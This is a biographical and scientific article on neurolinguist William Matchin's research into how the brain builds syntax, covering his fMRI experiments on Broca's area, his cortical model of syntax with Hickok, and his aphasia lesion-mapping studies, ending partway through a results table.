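# William Matchin, neurolinguist of syntax and aphasia

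## Training and first brain-imaging studies, 2005 to 2018

William Matchin is an associate professor of Communication Sciences and Disorders at the University of South Carolina, where he directs the NeuroSyntax Laboratory and studies how the brain builds sentences. He works within generative grammar, the research programme Noam Chomsky founded to describe the mental system behind a speaker's sentences. He accepts the theory but disputes where many researchers have located that system in the brain. He later joined the debate over large language models because of his commitment to the theory.

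Matchin's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a bachelor's degree in psychology, with a minor in linguistics, from the University of California, Irvine (2005 to 2009). In 2007 he became a research assistant to Gregory Hickok, a cognitive neuroscientist of speech and language, and he co-authored a brain-imaging paper before he graduated. He stayed at Irvine for a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience (2009 to 2014), which Hickok supervised with Jon Sprouse, a linguist who runs experiments on syntax. His dissertation was titled *Investigations of the syntax-brain relationship*. He then held two postdoctoral posts, one with Ellen Lau in the linguistics department of the University of Maryland (2014 to 2016) and the other with Rachel Mayberry and Eric Halgren at the University of California, San Diego (2016 to 2018).

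### Syntax and the case for Broca's area

Syntax is the system by which words combine into phrases and sentences. Its structures are hierarchical, meaning that phrases sit inside larger phrases. In "The nurse who called the doctor left early", the nurse is the one who left, although "doctor" is right next to "left". To understand this, the listener has to treat "the nurse who called the doctor" as a single unit and can't rely on word order alone. In Chomsky's recent theory, one basic operation, Merge, builds all such units. It joins "the" and "doctor" into a phrase, joins that phrase with "called", and can repeat without limit.

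Generative linguists separate competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real time. Merge belongs to the theory of competence. Brain scans, however, record activity while people understand or produce sentences, which also involves memory, attention and guesses about what comes next. To find Merge in the brain, researchers have to show that a response reflects the building of structure and not one of these other processes. Matchin's early experiments mostly address this difficulty.

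The usual candidate was Broca's area, a region of the left inferior frontal lobe made up of the pars opercularis at the back and the pars triangularis in front of it. It is named after Paul Broca, who told the Anthropological Society of Paris in 1861 that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech (Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher, 2012, *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*). His evidence came from aphasia, the loss or impairment of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke.

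In *Broca's Area, Sentence Comprehension, and Working Memory*, Rogalsky, Matchin and Hickok (2008) retrace how Broca's area later came to be linked with syntax in particular. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak in simple sentences that lack function words and endings, a pattern known as agrammatism. In the 1970s researchers found that many of them also misunderstand sentences such as "It was the squirrel that the raccoon chased". Either animal could chase the other, and the word order is unusual, so only the syntax shows who chased whom. They have no such trouble with "It was the nut that the squirrel ate", because they can work out the meaning from knowing that squirrels eat nuts. Since the same people had difficulty with both speaking and understanding, it was natural to infer that they had lost syntax itself. Imaging studies in the 1990s then found more activity in Broca's area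 for complex sentences than for simple ones.

Some researchers went on to place Merge itself there. In the abstract of a 2020 lecture, on the University of Georgia's page *William Matchin*, Matchin credits Angela Friederici (2017) with the proposal that Merge resides in the pars opercularis, and calls it inadequate on empirical and conceptual grounds. The proposal still has wide support. *Continuous Theta-Burst Stimulation on the Left Posterior Inferior Frontal Gyrus Perturbs Complex Syntactic Processing* (2024) cites a dozen works that connect Merge, or syntactic processing more generally, with this part of the brain.

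Researchers had reasons for doubt before Matchin entered the field. In 1983 Marcia Linebarger and colleagues showed that people with agrammatism could often judge whether a sentence was grammatical even when they could not understand it, which is hard to explain if they have lost their syntax. Damage to Broca's area also proved neither necessary nor sufficient for Broca's aphasia. A 1993 imaging study found that the area responded to lists of words, which have no syntax, but not to grammatical sentences with odd meanings.

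### Silent rehearsal as a rival explanation

If Broca's area is not building structure, something else must explain why complex sentences activate it. Rogalsky and colleagues tested one possibility, verbal working memory. They compared pairs like these:

- "The robber that stole the money was in the bank vault" (a subject relative, because "the robber" is the subject of "stole")
- "The money that the robber stole was in the bank vault" (an object relative, because "the money" is the object of "stole")

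In the object relative, the listener hears "the money" first and must remember it until hearing "stole". People can keep words in mind by repeating them silently, which psychologists call articulatory rehearsal. Broca's area helps produce speech, so its extra activity might come from this rehearsal. Researchers can test this by keeping the speech system busy with another task.

In the first experiment, 55 native English speakers listened to sentences and pointed to the matching picture out of three while either whispering "ba da ga da" repeatedly or tapping their fingers in a set sequence. The tapping controlled for the general burden of doing two things at once. On object relatives, people averaged 2.96 errors out of ten while whispering and 1.95 while tapping. Errors on active sentences, passives and subject relatives did not differ significantly between the two tasks. Silent rehearsal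 therefore helps people understand the hardest sentences.

The second experiment used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Fifteen people aged 18 to 23 judged whether sentences were plausible, with an occasional absurd one, such as a robber stolen by money, to keep them attentive. They did so with no second task, while whispering and while tapping. Without a second task both parts of Broca's area responded more to object relatives than to subject relatives, as earlier studies had found. The two parts then came apart:

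| | No second task | Whispering | Finger tapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pars opercularis | more active for object relatives | no significant difference | more active for object relatives |
| Pars triangularis | more active for object relatives | more active for object relatives | no significant difference |

In the pars opercularis, whispering alone produced as much activity as an object relative did, and whispering during a subject relative raised the response to the same level. Rogalsky and colleagues concluded that this region contributes to comprehension through rehearsal. The pattern fits that account well but does not prove it, because whispering may have raised activity to its maximum, which would hide any further effect, whether from rehearsal or from syntax. With 15 participants, a non-significant difference is also weak evidence that there was none. Rogalsky and colleagues tested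 each condition separately but did not directly test whether the difference between sentence types had shrunk.

The pars triangularis still showed a preference for object relatives during whispering, consistent with an earlier study by David Caplan and colleagues, so rehearsal could not explain it. Tapping eliminated the preference by lowering the response to object relatives, even though tapping alone did not activate the region. The three researchers considered whether the region had a general role in processing sequences, but judged this unlikely and left the question open.

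### From structure-building to prediction

Matchin's doctoral work studied the pars triangularis, part of Broca's area. One account tied Broca's area to syntactic movement. On this view, "the money" in "the money that the robber stole" starts as the object of "stole" and moves to the front, leaving a gap. Linguists call the link between the moved phrase, or filler, and the gap a filler-gap dependency. Activity in Broca's area increases with the distance between filler and gap. Earlier work had found no such increase for anaphora, where a pronoun refers back to a name, as in "Susan visited the Louvre when she was in Paris". Anaphora involves no movement, so the contrast seemed to favour the movement account.

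Matchin, Sprouse and Hickok (2014), in *A structural distance effect for backward anaphora in Broca's area*, pointed out that the two constructions also differ in what listeners expect. A listener who hears a filler knows that a gap must follow and starts searching for it at once, whereas a name creates no expectation of a later pronoun. They therefore reversed the order of name and pronoun, a construction called backward anaphora. Kazanina and colleagues (2007), who studied how people read such sentences, give the example "When she was in Paris, Susan visited the Louvre". Because "she" comes first, the reader looks ahead for a name. Backward anaphora thus sets off a search, as a filler-gap sentence does, but involves no movement, like ordinary anaphora.

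Backward anaphora should show the effect of distance in Broca's area if prediction explains that effect, but not if movement does. During fMRI, activity in the pars triangularis increased with distance in the backward anaphora sentences. Movement is therefore not required for the effect, though it could still add to the effect in filler-gap sentences. The result also does not cleanly separate prediction from memory, since a reader waiting for a name must also keep the unresolved pronoun in mind.

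A study of speaking also gave little support to the syntactic view. In *'Syntactic Perturbation' During Production Activates the Right IFG*, Matchin and Hickok (2016) disturbed the syntax of sentences while people were producing them, which should place more demand on any region that processes syntax. Broca's area showed no significant response to the disturbance, or to sentences compared with unstructured material. Matchin and Hickok acknowledged that their regions of interest may have combined sentence-selective tissue with other tissue, which would have diluted an effect. This concern is justified, because Fedorenko and colleagues had analysed each person's brain separately and found patches of Broca's area that respond specifically to language directly beside patches that respond to many sorts of mental effort. Averaging across the whole region, or across many differently shaped brains,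 can hide the difference between them.

At Maryland, Matchin turned to much simpler material. Several research groups had compared short phrases and sentences with unstructured words and had sometimes found activity in the inferior frontal lobe and in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove towards the rear of the temporal lobe. They took this as a sign of basic syntactic combination, but the effects varied widely between studies. In *The role of the IFG and pSTS in syntactic prediction*, Matchin, Hammerly and Lau (2017) proposed that both regions generate predictions about upcoming structure, which make comprehension easier but are not needed to build the structure.

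Their fMRI experiment had three levels of structure: unstructured lists, two-word phrases and short, simple sentences. Each had a version with real words and a "jabberwocky" version, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, in which invented words replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words. Jabberwocky keeps much of the syntax but removes most of the meaning, so a region that responds to structure itself should respond to both versions.

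A two-word phrase requires combination, so a region that combines words should respond more to phrases than to lists. The experiment was designed to encourage prediction only in the sentence condition, so a region involved in prediction should show an increased response only to sentences. The pars triangularis, the neighbouring pars orbitalis and the posterior superior temporal sulcus all fit the pattern for prediction. They were more active for sentences than for lists or phrases, with both real words and jabberwocky, and no more active for phrases than for lists. Activity in the pars opercularis was consistent with a role in verbal working memory, in keeping with the 2008 result. In the anterior temporal lobe, activity rose with each increase in structure, but only for real words, which suggested that this region combines meanings.

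The strength of this evidence depends on how one interprets the missing response to phrases. Sentences require more combining than two-word phrases, and the effect of combining just two words may be too weak for fMRI to detect. If so, a region that builds structure could show the same pattern of responses as one that predicts it.

Later evidence from brain stimulation also counts somewhat against the prediction account. *Online neurostimulation of Broca's area does not interfere with syntactic predictions* (2022) reports an experiment that applied magnetic pulses to the area while recording electrical brain activity. The pulses did not disrupt syntactic prediction. But the experiment used two-word combinations, for which Matchin, Hammerly and Lau had not expected Broca's area to make predictions.

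On the prediction account, fMRI activity in the pars triangularis reflects performance, and a theory of competence does not describe what a listener does from one moment to the next. Matchin addressed that gap in a talk at UC Irvine in January 2017. According to the abstract in UC San Diego's *William Matchin is giving a colloquium talk at UC Irvine* (2017), mainstream generative grammar explains the nature of syntactic structure with the simplest possible building blocks, but its connection to real-time sentence processing is "entirely unclear". Rival "lexicalist" theories, which start from larger, ready-made pieces of structure, have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In the talk's title, Matchin promised an integrated theory.

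### Sentences without speech

All these experiments used spoken or written English. The superior temporal sulcus lies close to the auditory cortex, so its response to sentences might depend on hearing or speaking. Researchers can test this with sign languages, which have their own syntax and which deaf children of signing parents acquire much as hearing children acquire speech.

In San Diego, Matchin worked with Mayberry, Halgren and others on an fMRI study of deaf native users of American Sign Language, published as *The Cortical Organization of Syntactic Processing Is Supramodal* (Matchin, Ilkbasaran and colleagues, 2021). The participants watched 180 strings of signs and did a recognition task with pictures. Each string had six signs, which formed a list of unrelated signs, three two-sign phrases, or one sentence, so the amount of structure increased across the three types while the length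 stayed the same.

The signers were faster and more accurate on the picture task when the signs formed sentences. Complex sentences engaged the front and rear of the superior temporal sulcus, mainly on the left, while strings with little or no structure engaged the rear of the sulcus on both sides and visual areas further back.

Matchin had already described these results in *Abstractness, innateness, and modality-independence of language* (2017), a conference report. He compared the signers' activation with his own results for English and those of Christophe Pallier and colleagues for French, and found "almost perfect overlap" in the superior temporal sulcus. The maps came from separate experiments with different participants, and he did not test the overlap statistically. Still, the response cannot depend on sound, because it occurs in people who have never relied on hearing for language.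 The region's exact function is less certain, because a six-sign sentence has both more syntax and a richer meaning than a list.

Matchin thought the finding also mattered to how language evolved. At the 2017 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, the neurobiologist Erich Jarvis argued in a lecture that human language is continuous with the vocal learning of songbirds and other animals. Matchin objected that the lecture left out sign language. He reasoned that if a full language can exist without the voice, a theory of vocal learning cannot explain language as a whole. Jarvis came to see the team's poster and, by Matchin's account, seemed to be changing his mind.

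Matchin's view of the temporal lobe was also changing. In the March 2017 *Cortex* paper, he had treated the posterior superior temporal sulcus, like the pars triangularis, as a source of predictions that were helpful but not essential. That autumn, he and Hickok presented a poster titled *A syntax area in the posterior superior temporal sulcus*, and this idea was central to the model they later published.

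## A model of syntax in the cortex, 2016 to 2023

Matchin told his Irvine audience in January 2017 that generative grammar had no clear connection to real-time processing, but he had already sketched one in a two-part essay published in September 2016 on *Faculty of Language*, a blog run by the linguist Norbert Hornstein. He wrote the essay towards the end of his time at Maryland and addressed it to syntacticians, whose help he wanted.

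### The order of building and the order of hearing

If Merge describes something the brain does during listening, it seems to work in the wrong direction. In "The nurse called the doctor", Merge attaches "the nurse" last, after building "called the doctor". But a listener hears "the nurse" first and starts interpreting at once. By the word "called", she has a subject and a verb and expects an object.

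Generative linguists usually reply that Merge belongs to competence, not performance. In *Brains and syntax*, Matchin (2016) accepted this and even advised syntacticians to keep the distinction, because behaviour involves too much for them to explain at once. But the distinction left him with nothing to test, since he did not know whether Merge should be active while someone hears a sentence, how a listener repairs a wrong analysis, or whether memory contains larger pieces of structure as well as single words. His scans showed that certain regions respond to structure, but he could not say whether they were "Merge areas" or something else.

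Other researchers had tried to match parts of Chomsky's older theory, such as movement and the rules for pronouns, to separate areas of cortex. Matchin judged that this effort had "completely failed". As he saw it, he could either adopt a lexicalist grammar and give up many of the insights he valued, or work out how people use a Minimalist grammar, the recent version of Chomsky's theory, which reduces syntax to little more than a stock of words and Merge. He preferred the second option, partly because he feared for the theory's standing. He wrote that hardly anyone mentioned generative grammar at the yearly conference on the neurobiology of language.

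### Treelets

His solution starts from the fact that Merge treats a phrase it has built, such as "the doctor", as if it were a single word. People store words in long-term memory, but Minimalist theory did not extend this to phrases. Matchin asked why not, and proposed that people also store some of the structures Merge has built. He called these "treelets", after the branching diagrams linguists draw. He took the idea from tree-adjoining grammar, a formalism that builds sentences by fitting small trees together, and from a 2002 book by Robert Frank that combined this formalism with Minimalism.

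A treelet can include its words, or it can be a frame with open slots, such as a verb phrase with room for a verb and an object. A listener then understands a sentence mostly by retrieving treelets from left to right and filling their slots. A listener who has misread the structure drops one treelet and retrieves another. Merge may hardly run during this process, because it created the treelets earlier in the person's life. The structure of a sentence therefore comes from the bottom up, as the theory requires, even though the listener assembles it in the order of hearing.

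A syntactician who commented on the first post had independently suggested something similar, using an analogy from arithmetic. Someone who often multiplies the same two numbers will remember the answer and stop calculating it, but the answer is still correct only because it obeys the rules of multiplication. Stored phrases would likewise obey the rules of grammar.

Matchin placed the store of words and treelets in the posterior temporal lobe and the retrieval operations in the pars triangularis. He gave Merge no area of its own and thought it might be a property of the connections between regions or of individual neurons. He concluded that "there isn't a 'syntax area' to be found". Under this model, a person with damage to Broca's area should understand most sentences but have trouble with long-distance dependencies, prediction and correcting wrong analyses. Damage to the posterior temporal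 lobe should seriously impair both speaking and understanding.

The proposal removes the conflict over direction. But if listeners rarely use Merge, the usual experiments comparing sentences with word lists can reveal only storage and retrieval, as Matchin acknowledged. The proposal also has trouble explaining islands, which are clauses that nothing can move out of. The "because" clause in "What did the nurse leave because the doctor said?" is an island, so English speakers reject the question. Listeners don't even look for a gap inside an island, and it is unclear why they would respect this restriction if they are only fitting stored pieces together. The syntactician who made the arithmetic analogy conceded that this remained a mystery on his view.

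### The 2020 model

Matchin and Hickok published their full model in *The Cortical Organization of Syntax*, which appeared online in October 2019 and in print in 2020. The model involves the same two regions, with different functions.

The first is the posterior middle temporal gyrus and the lower bank of the superior temporal sulcus just above it. Matchin and Hickok propose that this region handles hierarchical structure, meaning which words form a phrase and which phrase is the subject or object of which verb. It connects areas that recognise speech with areas in the temporal and parietal lobes that deal with concepts. The region matters equally to speaking and listening because both need hierarchical structure.

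The second is the pars triangularis, which converts the hierarchy into a sequence of words and endings. A hierarchy does not fix word order: the object depends on the verb in the same way in English and Japanese, but English puts it after the verb and Japanese puts it before. Matchin and Hickok tie this region mainly to production because a speaker has to supply the order, whereas a listener receives the words already in order. They assign the sounds of speech and their rehearsal to the pars opercularis.

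A short sentence shows how the parts fit together. Yeaton, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning psycholinguistics, neuroscience, and aphasiology with respect to grammatical encoding*, a preprint that Matchin co-wrote, discuss "She was handing him some broccoli", which the psychologists Kathryn Bock and Willem Levelt used in 1994 to explain how people speak:

1. The speaker has a message in mind: a woman, a man, some broccoli and an act of handing.
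2. The posterior temporal region supplies the words, without their sounds, and gives each a grammatical role. "She" becomes the subject, "broccoli" the thing handed and "him" the recipient. The words have no order yet.
3. The frontal region puts the subject before the verb and "some" before "broccoli", and adds "was" and "-ing".
4. Other regions turn the sequence into sounds and movements of the mouth.

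A listener begins with the sounds. The posterior temporal region identifies the grammatical roles and passes them to the areas that process concepts. The frontal region can help, for instance by predicting after "handing" that a recipient and an object will follow, but the listener can usually understand the sentence without it.

The model therefore predicts different symptoms from damage to each region. A speaker with frontal damage would still know who handed what to whom but would struggle to produce the sequence, and might say "She hand broccoli". In this pattern, called agrammatism, comprehension should be largely intact. A speaker with posterior temporal damage might say "She was handed him to some broccoli", which is fluent and has plenty of function words but combines them wrongly. Clinicians call this paragrammatism. This speaker should also have difficulty understanding sentences,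 because comprehension depends on the same region.

In 2016 Matchin proposed that the frontal region handled retrieval in both speaking and listening. By 2020 he thought it mainly ordered words for speech, and its role in comprehension had become what Yeaton (2022), in *The Neurobiology of Syntax*, calls a "mental rewind button". The posterior temporal region, which he had treated as a store of structures, had become the centre of syntactic processing. The 2017 poster's claim of "a syntax area" there seems to contradict the 2016 claim that no such area existed. Both can be true if the earlier claim concerned only Merge, because a region can process hierarchical structures without being where Merge first created them. The idea of treelets survives as the more general principle that words and syntactic rules are part of one system.

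### Testing the difference between speaking and understanding

An obvious problem for the model was that the frontal and posterior temporal regions usually respond to syntax in much the same way in fMRI studies of comprehension. In *Syntax-Sensitive Regions of the Posterior Inferior Frontal Gyrus and the Posterior Temporal Lobe*, Matchin and Wood (2020) suspected that a difference between the regions would appear only if the same people both produced and perceived syntax in the scanner.

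Twenty adults aged 18 to 32 read four-syllable items, which were pairs of jabberwocky phrases such as "these clopes this pand", pairs of unrelated nouns such as "hermit dogma", or pairs of invented words such as "perwoth lerris". In each trial they read one item and then rested, read one item and silently repeated it three times, or read three items in a row. Matchin and Wood measured production by subtracting brain activity in the trials with rest from activity in the trials with repetition, and perception by comparing the reading of three items with doing nothing. In each person they analysed only the parts of the two regions that responded more to the phrases than to the other material, which avoids the averaging problem in Matchin's earlier study of speaking.

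Matchin and Wood expected the frontal region to respond more to production than to perception, and the posterior temporal region to respond about equally to both. Instead, the frontal region responded about equally to both, and the posterior temporal region responded more to perception. The balance between the two tasks still differed between the regions in the direction the model predicts, and this interaction was strong (p < 0.001 with either way of selecting the tissue).

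They suggested that some participants had repeated the phrases as strings of sounds, without rebuilding the syntax each time. That is plausible, since the task didn't require participants to rebuild it, but the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the result. They attributed the frontal response during reading to prediction. Another weakness of the comparison is that its measure of perception included every difference between reading and rest, so a posterior region that simply responds strongly to written language could produce the same interaction.

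### Merge in the pars opercularis

Yeaton's thesis compares the model with four others, which he identifies by their main proponents: Angela Friederici, Peter Hagoort, Liina Pylkkänen and Evelina Fedorenko. The models differ most clearly on what the two regions do.

| Model | Inferior frontal lobe | Posterior temporal lobe |
|---|---|---|
| Matchin and Hickok | orders words and endings, mainly for speech | processes hierarchical structure in speaking and understanding |
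| Friederici | performs Merge, in the pars opercularis | works out who did what to whom |
| Hagoort | combines stored frames into sentences | stores words and their syntactic frames |
| Pylkkänen | probably handles long-distance dependencies | combines words, possibly by syntax |
| Fedorenko | supports words and syntax together | supports words and syntax together |

Matchin's treelet proposal was close to Hagoort's model, with structures stored at the back of the cortex and operations on them at the front. The 2020 model differed by placing the hierarchy itself at the back.

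Friederici shares Matchin's commitment to generative grammar. She regards syntax as the part of language that builds hierarchies, and as a biological endowment unique to humans. With Emiliano Zaccarella she proposed that the pars opercularis performs Merge in two steps, first grouping words into a string and then giving the string a hierarchical structure. In their account, the region converts sequences into hierarchies when a person listens and does the reverse when a person speaks.

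Matchin's conceptual objection follows from the 2016 essay. Interpreting a response in the pars opercularis as Merge requires assuming that listeners perform Merge as they hear each phrase, which the theory of competence does not claim. His empirical objection is that damage confined to Broca's area causes only minor language problems. If the region built hierarchies for both speaking and understanding, its loss should disrupt both. *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia* (2023) found frontal cortex critical only for production. Timing also favours the posterior region. *Multiple dimensions of syntactic structure are resolved earliest in posterior temporal cortex* (2024) reports recordings made inside people's brains as they processed short phrases and agreement errors such as "they runs". The posterior temporal lobe responded about 300 milliseconds after the verb began, and the inferior frontal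 lobe at 500. The region that responds first need not be the one that builds the structure, but this order fits poorly with an account in which the frontal lobe builds it.

The imaging evidence fits Friederici's account better. *Syntactic processing engages the semantic control network*, a meta-analysis from 2026, found the most consistent activation for syntax in the pars opercularis, where she places Merge, and not in the pars triangularis. Most of the pooled studies compared complex sentences with simpler ones, so silent rehearsal may explain part of the effect, as it did in the 2008 experiment. Rehearsal is a less convincing explanation for Matchin and Wood's own data. When they compared phrases with lists of real words, the frontal response also centred on the pars opercularis, and they considered two-word phrases too simple to strain working memory. They called for more research. The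 choice of the pars triangularis is one of the less secure parts of the model.

### One network for words and syntax

Fedorenko's challenge goes further, because she denies that any region specialises in syntax. In *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings throughout the language network* (2020), Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues located the language areas in each participant's brain and ran three fMRI experiments that varied either the syntax or the words. They found no area that responded more to changes in syntax than to changes in words. They inferred that the mind does not process syntax separately from word meanings, and presented this as evidence against the central place Chomsky gives syntax.

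In *Lexico-semantics obscures lexical syntax*, Matchin (2023) replied that the experiments could not separate syntax from word meaning. In one, participants read "The protestor quoted the leader" and then "The striker cited the chief". Fedorenko and colleagues counted this as a change of meaning. But words also have syntactic properties, such as being a noun or taking an object, and retrieving a new word means retrieving these too. A region devoted to syntax should therefore respond whenever the words change. By the same reasoning, it should respond more to real words than to invented ones.

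Matchin traced the mistake to Steven Pinker, whose popular books divided language into a dictionary of words with meanings and a set of rules for combining them. In Chomsky's theory, syntax builds structures from words, and sound and meaning come afterwards. Matchin's example is the word "book", which refers to an object when we say its pages are torn and to a text when we say it challenges its readers. He did not insist that Chomsky was right. Construction grammar, the main alternative, also gives words syntactic properties, as do the leading psychological theories of word production.

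He also pointed out that one of the experiments had found a preference for syntax in the posterior temporal lobe when Fedorenko and colleagues used a comparison more sensitive to syntax to select the tissue. He argued that brain damage is better evidence than activation because it can show that a region is necessary for a task.

The criticism of the experiments is sound, but it also applies to earlier studies with similar designs that had reported separate areas for syntax and meaning, as Matchin accepted. His last argument in the article is that Chomsky's theory makes no prediction about how much cortex syntax should occupy, and that a small change in the brain's wiring could have been enough to produce it. If so, Fedorenko's results do not count against the theory, but finding a syntax area would not support it either. The 2020 model is more vulnerable to such results because it names a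 region.

In *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network* (2024), Shain, Kean and colleagues revisited the 2011 French study by Pallier and colleagues, whose results Matchin had compared with his own. Participants in that study read strings of 12 words, which ranged from unconnected words through shorter chunks to one complete sentence. Some strings used real words and others jabberwocky. In the frontal and posterior temporal regions, activity rose with chunk length by the same amount for both, which suggested that these regions process pure syntax. Shain and colleagues objected that different people had read the real words and the jabberwocky, and that Pallier's team had used the same data to choose the regions and to measure them.

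In three new experiments with 75 participants, they found that areas throughout the network were sensitive to both syntax and meaning, and that any specialisation was "primarily a matter of degree rather than kind". Their design avoids much of Matchin's objection because longer chunks add structure without adding words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroscience of Syntax* draws the same conclusion and adds that it holds for recordings from inside the brain.

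Yeaton, Fahey and colleagues answer that two regions can respond to the same things for different reasons. Choosing the roles of words and putting words in order both involve words and syntax, so both regions should show both effects. This is a fair reply, and it means that if the regions respond alike during reading, only studies of production or brain damage can reveal the difference. Shain and colleagues' results rule out a strict version of the model in which only the posterior temporal region responds to structure, but they leave open whether that region is the essential one.

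### Later assessments

In the 2025 preprint, Yeaton and colleagues also tie the model to Bock and Levelt's established theory of speaking, in which people choose words and their roles before fixing their order. Slips of the tongue support this division. Someone who says "I went to get my park trucked" has swapped two content words but left the ending "-ed" in place, as if the frame of the sentence were separate from the words that fill it. But people who had just encountered the word "trump", which sounds like "truck", were more likely to describe a truck towing a car as "The car is being towed by a truck". The sound of a word had influenced its grammatical role, which should not happen if speakers settle roles before sounds. Yeaton and colleagues suggest that the effect might arise later, when speakers check a sentence before saying it. They also concede that the two brain systems do not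 match Bock and Levelt's stages exactly.

Elliot Murphy, a neurolinguist who shares Matchin's Chomskyan view of language, gives a more independent assessment. In *Resurrections and Insurrections in the Neurobiology of Language* (2026), he reviews Hickok's book *Wired for Words* (2025), which presents a slightly updated version of the model. Murphy calls the model "one of the more compelling models in the literature" but finds it incomplete. Meta-analyses of syntax repeatedly show a third area, in the posterior middle frontal gyrus above Broca's area. Hickok admits that he long ignored this area in his own data, and now thinks it plans the rhythm and intonation of phrases. Murphy suspects that it holds one phrase while the brain builds another, which a speaker must do to join "the man" to "saw the boy". He also finds no clear account of filler-gap and other dependencies in the book.

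The review also records a disagreement between the model's two creators. Hickok argues in the book that language evolved from the systems that use the senses to guide movement, and that Merge might be a kind of sequencing. In a post in November 2025, Matchin objected that the recursive structure of language is organised around meaning and uses sensory and motor systems only for communication. Hickok told Murphy that he was describing the system's architecture, not its computations, and that such an architecture might well compute Merge. Murphy sides with Matchin, arguing that sequencing belongs with word order and Merge with hierarchy. The 2020 model depends on that distinction because it assigns hierarchy to the temporal lobe and sequence to the frontal lobe.

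## Aphasia research at South Carolina, 2018 to 2026

Matchin and Hickok's model predicts different speech errors after damage to the frontal and posterior temporal regions. Testing this prediction requires brain scans and speech recordings from many people with aphasia, and Matchin gained access to both when he moved from San Diego to the University of South Carolina in 2018. According to the Arnold School of Public Health's *NeuroSyntax Laboratory* page, the laboratory he directs aims to develop a model of syntax in the brain that also covers aphasia. The laboratory also studies how learning a language late affects the brain, which continues his interest in sign language.

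Matchin's main local collaborator is Julius Fridriksson, who leads the Center for the Study of Aphasia Recovery. Matchin was a co-investigator on the centre's federal grant for 2021 to 2025, according to his curriculum vitae. His aphasia studies draw on a database of stroke survivors that researchers at the university and at the Medical University of South Carolina built over about 15 years. The same people appear in several of the studies, so the results are not independent confirmations of one another.

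Matchin became a consulting editor of the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* in 2020 and an associate editor of *Frontiers in Language Sciences* in 2022, and still held both posts in June 2023. He was programme chair-elect of the Society for the Neurobiology of Language for 2022 to 2023. He was an assistant professor in June 2023, and the University of South Carolina now lists him as an associate professor.

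### How lesion-symptom mapping works

Lesion-symptom mapping relates the site of brain damage to the severity of a deficit across many patients. In Matchin's studies it has four steps:

1. An expert marks the damaged tissue on each person's brain scan without knowing how that person did on the language tests.
2. Software fits every brain to a standard template, so that the same location can be compared across people.
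3. At each point, or in each region, the researchers test whether people with more damage there have lower scores.
4. They shuffle the scores thousands of times to learn how strong a relationship chance alone would produce, and keep only stronger ones.

An fMRI scan shows that a region is active during a task, but the task may not depend on that region. Broca's area, for instance, might respond to a sentence because the listener is rehearsing it. If people with damage to a region reliably lose an ability, the ability probably depends on that region. Studying lesions also helps when an fMRI experiment cannot separate syntax from meaning. Matchin, Basilakos and colleagues, in *Functional differentiation in the language network revealed by lesion-symptom mapping* (2022), give the example of "dog bites man", where reversing the nouns changes both the syntax and the meaning.

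Lesion mapping can also mislead. Strokes follow the blood vessels, so neighbouring regions are often damaged together, and a region may appear important only because it lies beside one that is. Larger strokes cause more severe aphasia and damage more regions, so researchers have to allow for lesion volume. Damage can also cut the white matter, the fibres that connect distant regions. Del Gaizo, Fridriksson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mapping Language Networks Using the Structural and Dynamic Brain Connectomes* that conventional lesion mapping does not measure lost connections beyond the lesion. Matchin's patients had their strokes at least six months before testing, so some had time to recover abilities that the damaged region once supported.

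### Agrammatism and paragrammatism

The psychiatrist Karl Kleist distinguished agrammatism from paragrammatism in 1914. Later researchers paid far more attention to agrammatism, and some suspected that the two had the same cause. On their view, people who find speaking difficult leave out words, while fluent speakers with the same grammatical problem produce long, faulty sentences. Claus Heeschen and Herman Kolk supported this view with evidence that agrammatic speakers made paragrammatic errors when they had to speak faster than usual.

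Matchin, Basilakos and colleagues (2020), in *Agrammatism and paragrammatism*, tested whether the two patterns follow damage to different regions. They recorded 100 people with aphasia retelling the story of Cinderella after looking through a picture book. Four raters, including Matchin, watched the videos without knowing where the damage was. They could classify 53 people: 11 as agrammatic, 21 as paragrammatic, 4 as both and 17 as neither. The speech of the two main groups sounded quite different:

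- **Agrammatic:** "two girls and boy bad"; "Cinderella one shoe"
- **Paragrammatic:** "she was met the prince"; "I want to find this girl that I saw you"

In the last example the speaker has put "you" in the gap that belongs to "this girl". Another paragrammatic speaker said "the queen and king is there". Each noun is singular, but the verb should agree with the whole phrase, which is plural. Matchin and his co-authors took such errors as a sign that the speaker had lost hierarchical structure.

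After the researchers controlled for lesion volume, damage to Broca's area was associated with agrammatism (p = 0.001) but not paragrammatism (p = 0.93). Damage to the posterior superior and middle temporal gyri was associated with paragrammatism (p < 0.001) but not agrammatism (p = 0.87). This double dissociation remained when they also controlled for speaking rate, which counts against the idea that fluency alone separates the two groups.

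The study's main weakness was its classification of paragrammatism. When the raters judged ten people again separately, their agreement was very good for agrammatism (kappa = 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much lower for paragrammatism (kappa = 0.25). They reached a consensus through discussion, but raters who share a theory may agree for the wrong reasons. Lesions in the agrammatic group were about twice as large as those in the paragrammatic group. Of the 15 people with agrammatism, including those who also had paragrammatism, 12 had apraxia of speech, a difficulty in planning speech movements. The study also left out 45 people who said too little or were too hard to understand, probably including some with the most severe agrammatism.

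### Comparing the regions directly

A significant effect in one region and none in another does not prove that the regions differ, because the second effect may have just missed the threshold. Researchers need to test the difference itself, and the 2020 study had not done so. Matchin and colleagues did this in 2022 with three overlapping groups. They took their regions from Matchin's 2017 fMRI study and used four measures:

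- matching pictures to sentences such as "it is the boy that the girl chases", after allowing for scores on simple active sentences
- ratings of agrammatism
- pointing to named objects, shapes, letters and parts of the body
- naming as many animals as possible in a minute

They made five comparisons and set the threshold at p < 0.01 to allow for that number.

| Deficit | People | Region expected to matter more | Compared with | Result |
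|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding complex sentences | 121 | posterior middle temporal gyrus | inferior frontal gyrus | p = 0.003 |
| Agrammatism | 92 | inferior frontal gyrus | posterior middle temporal gyrus | p = 0.075 |
| Agrammatism | 92 | inferior frontal gyrus | anterior superior temporal sulcus | p = 0.356 |
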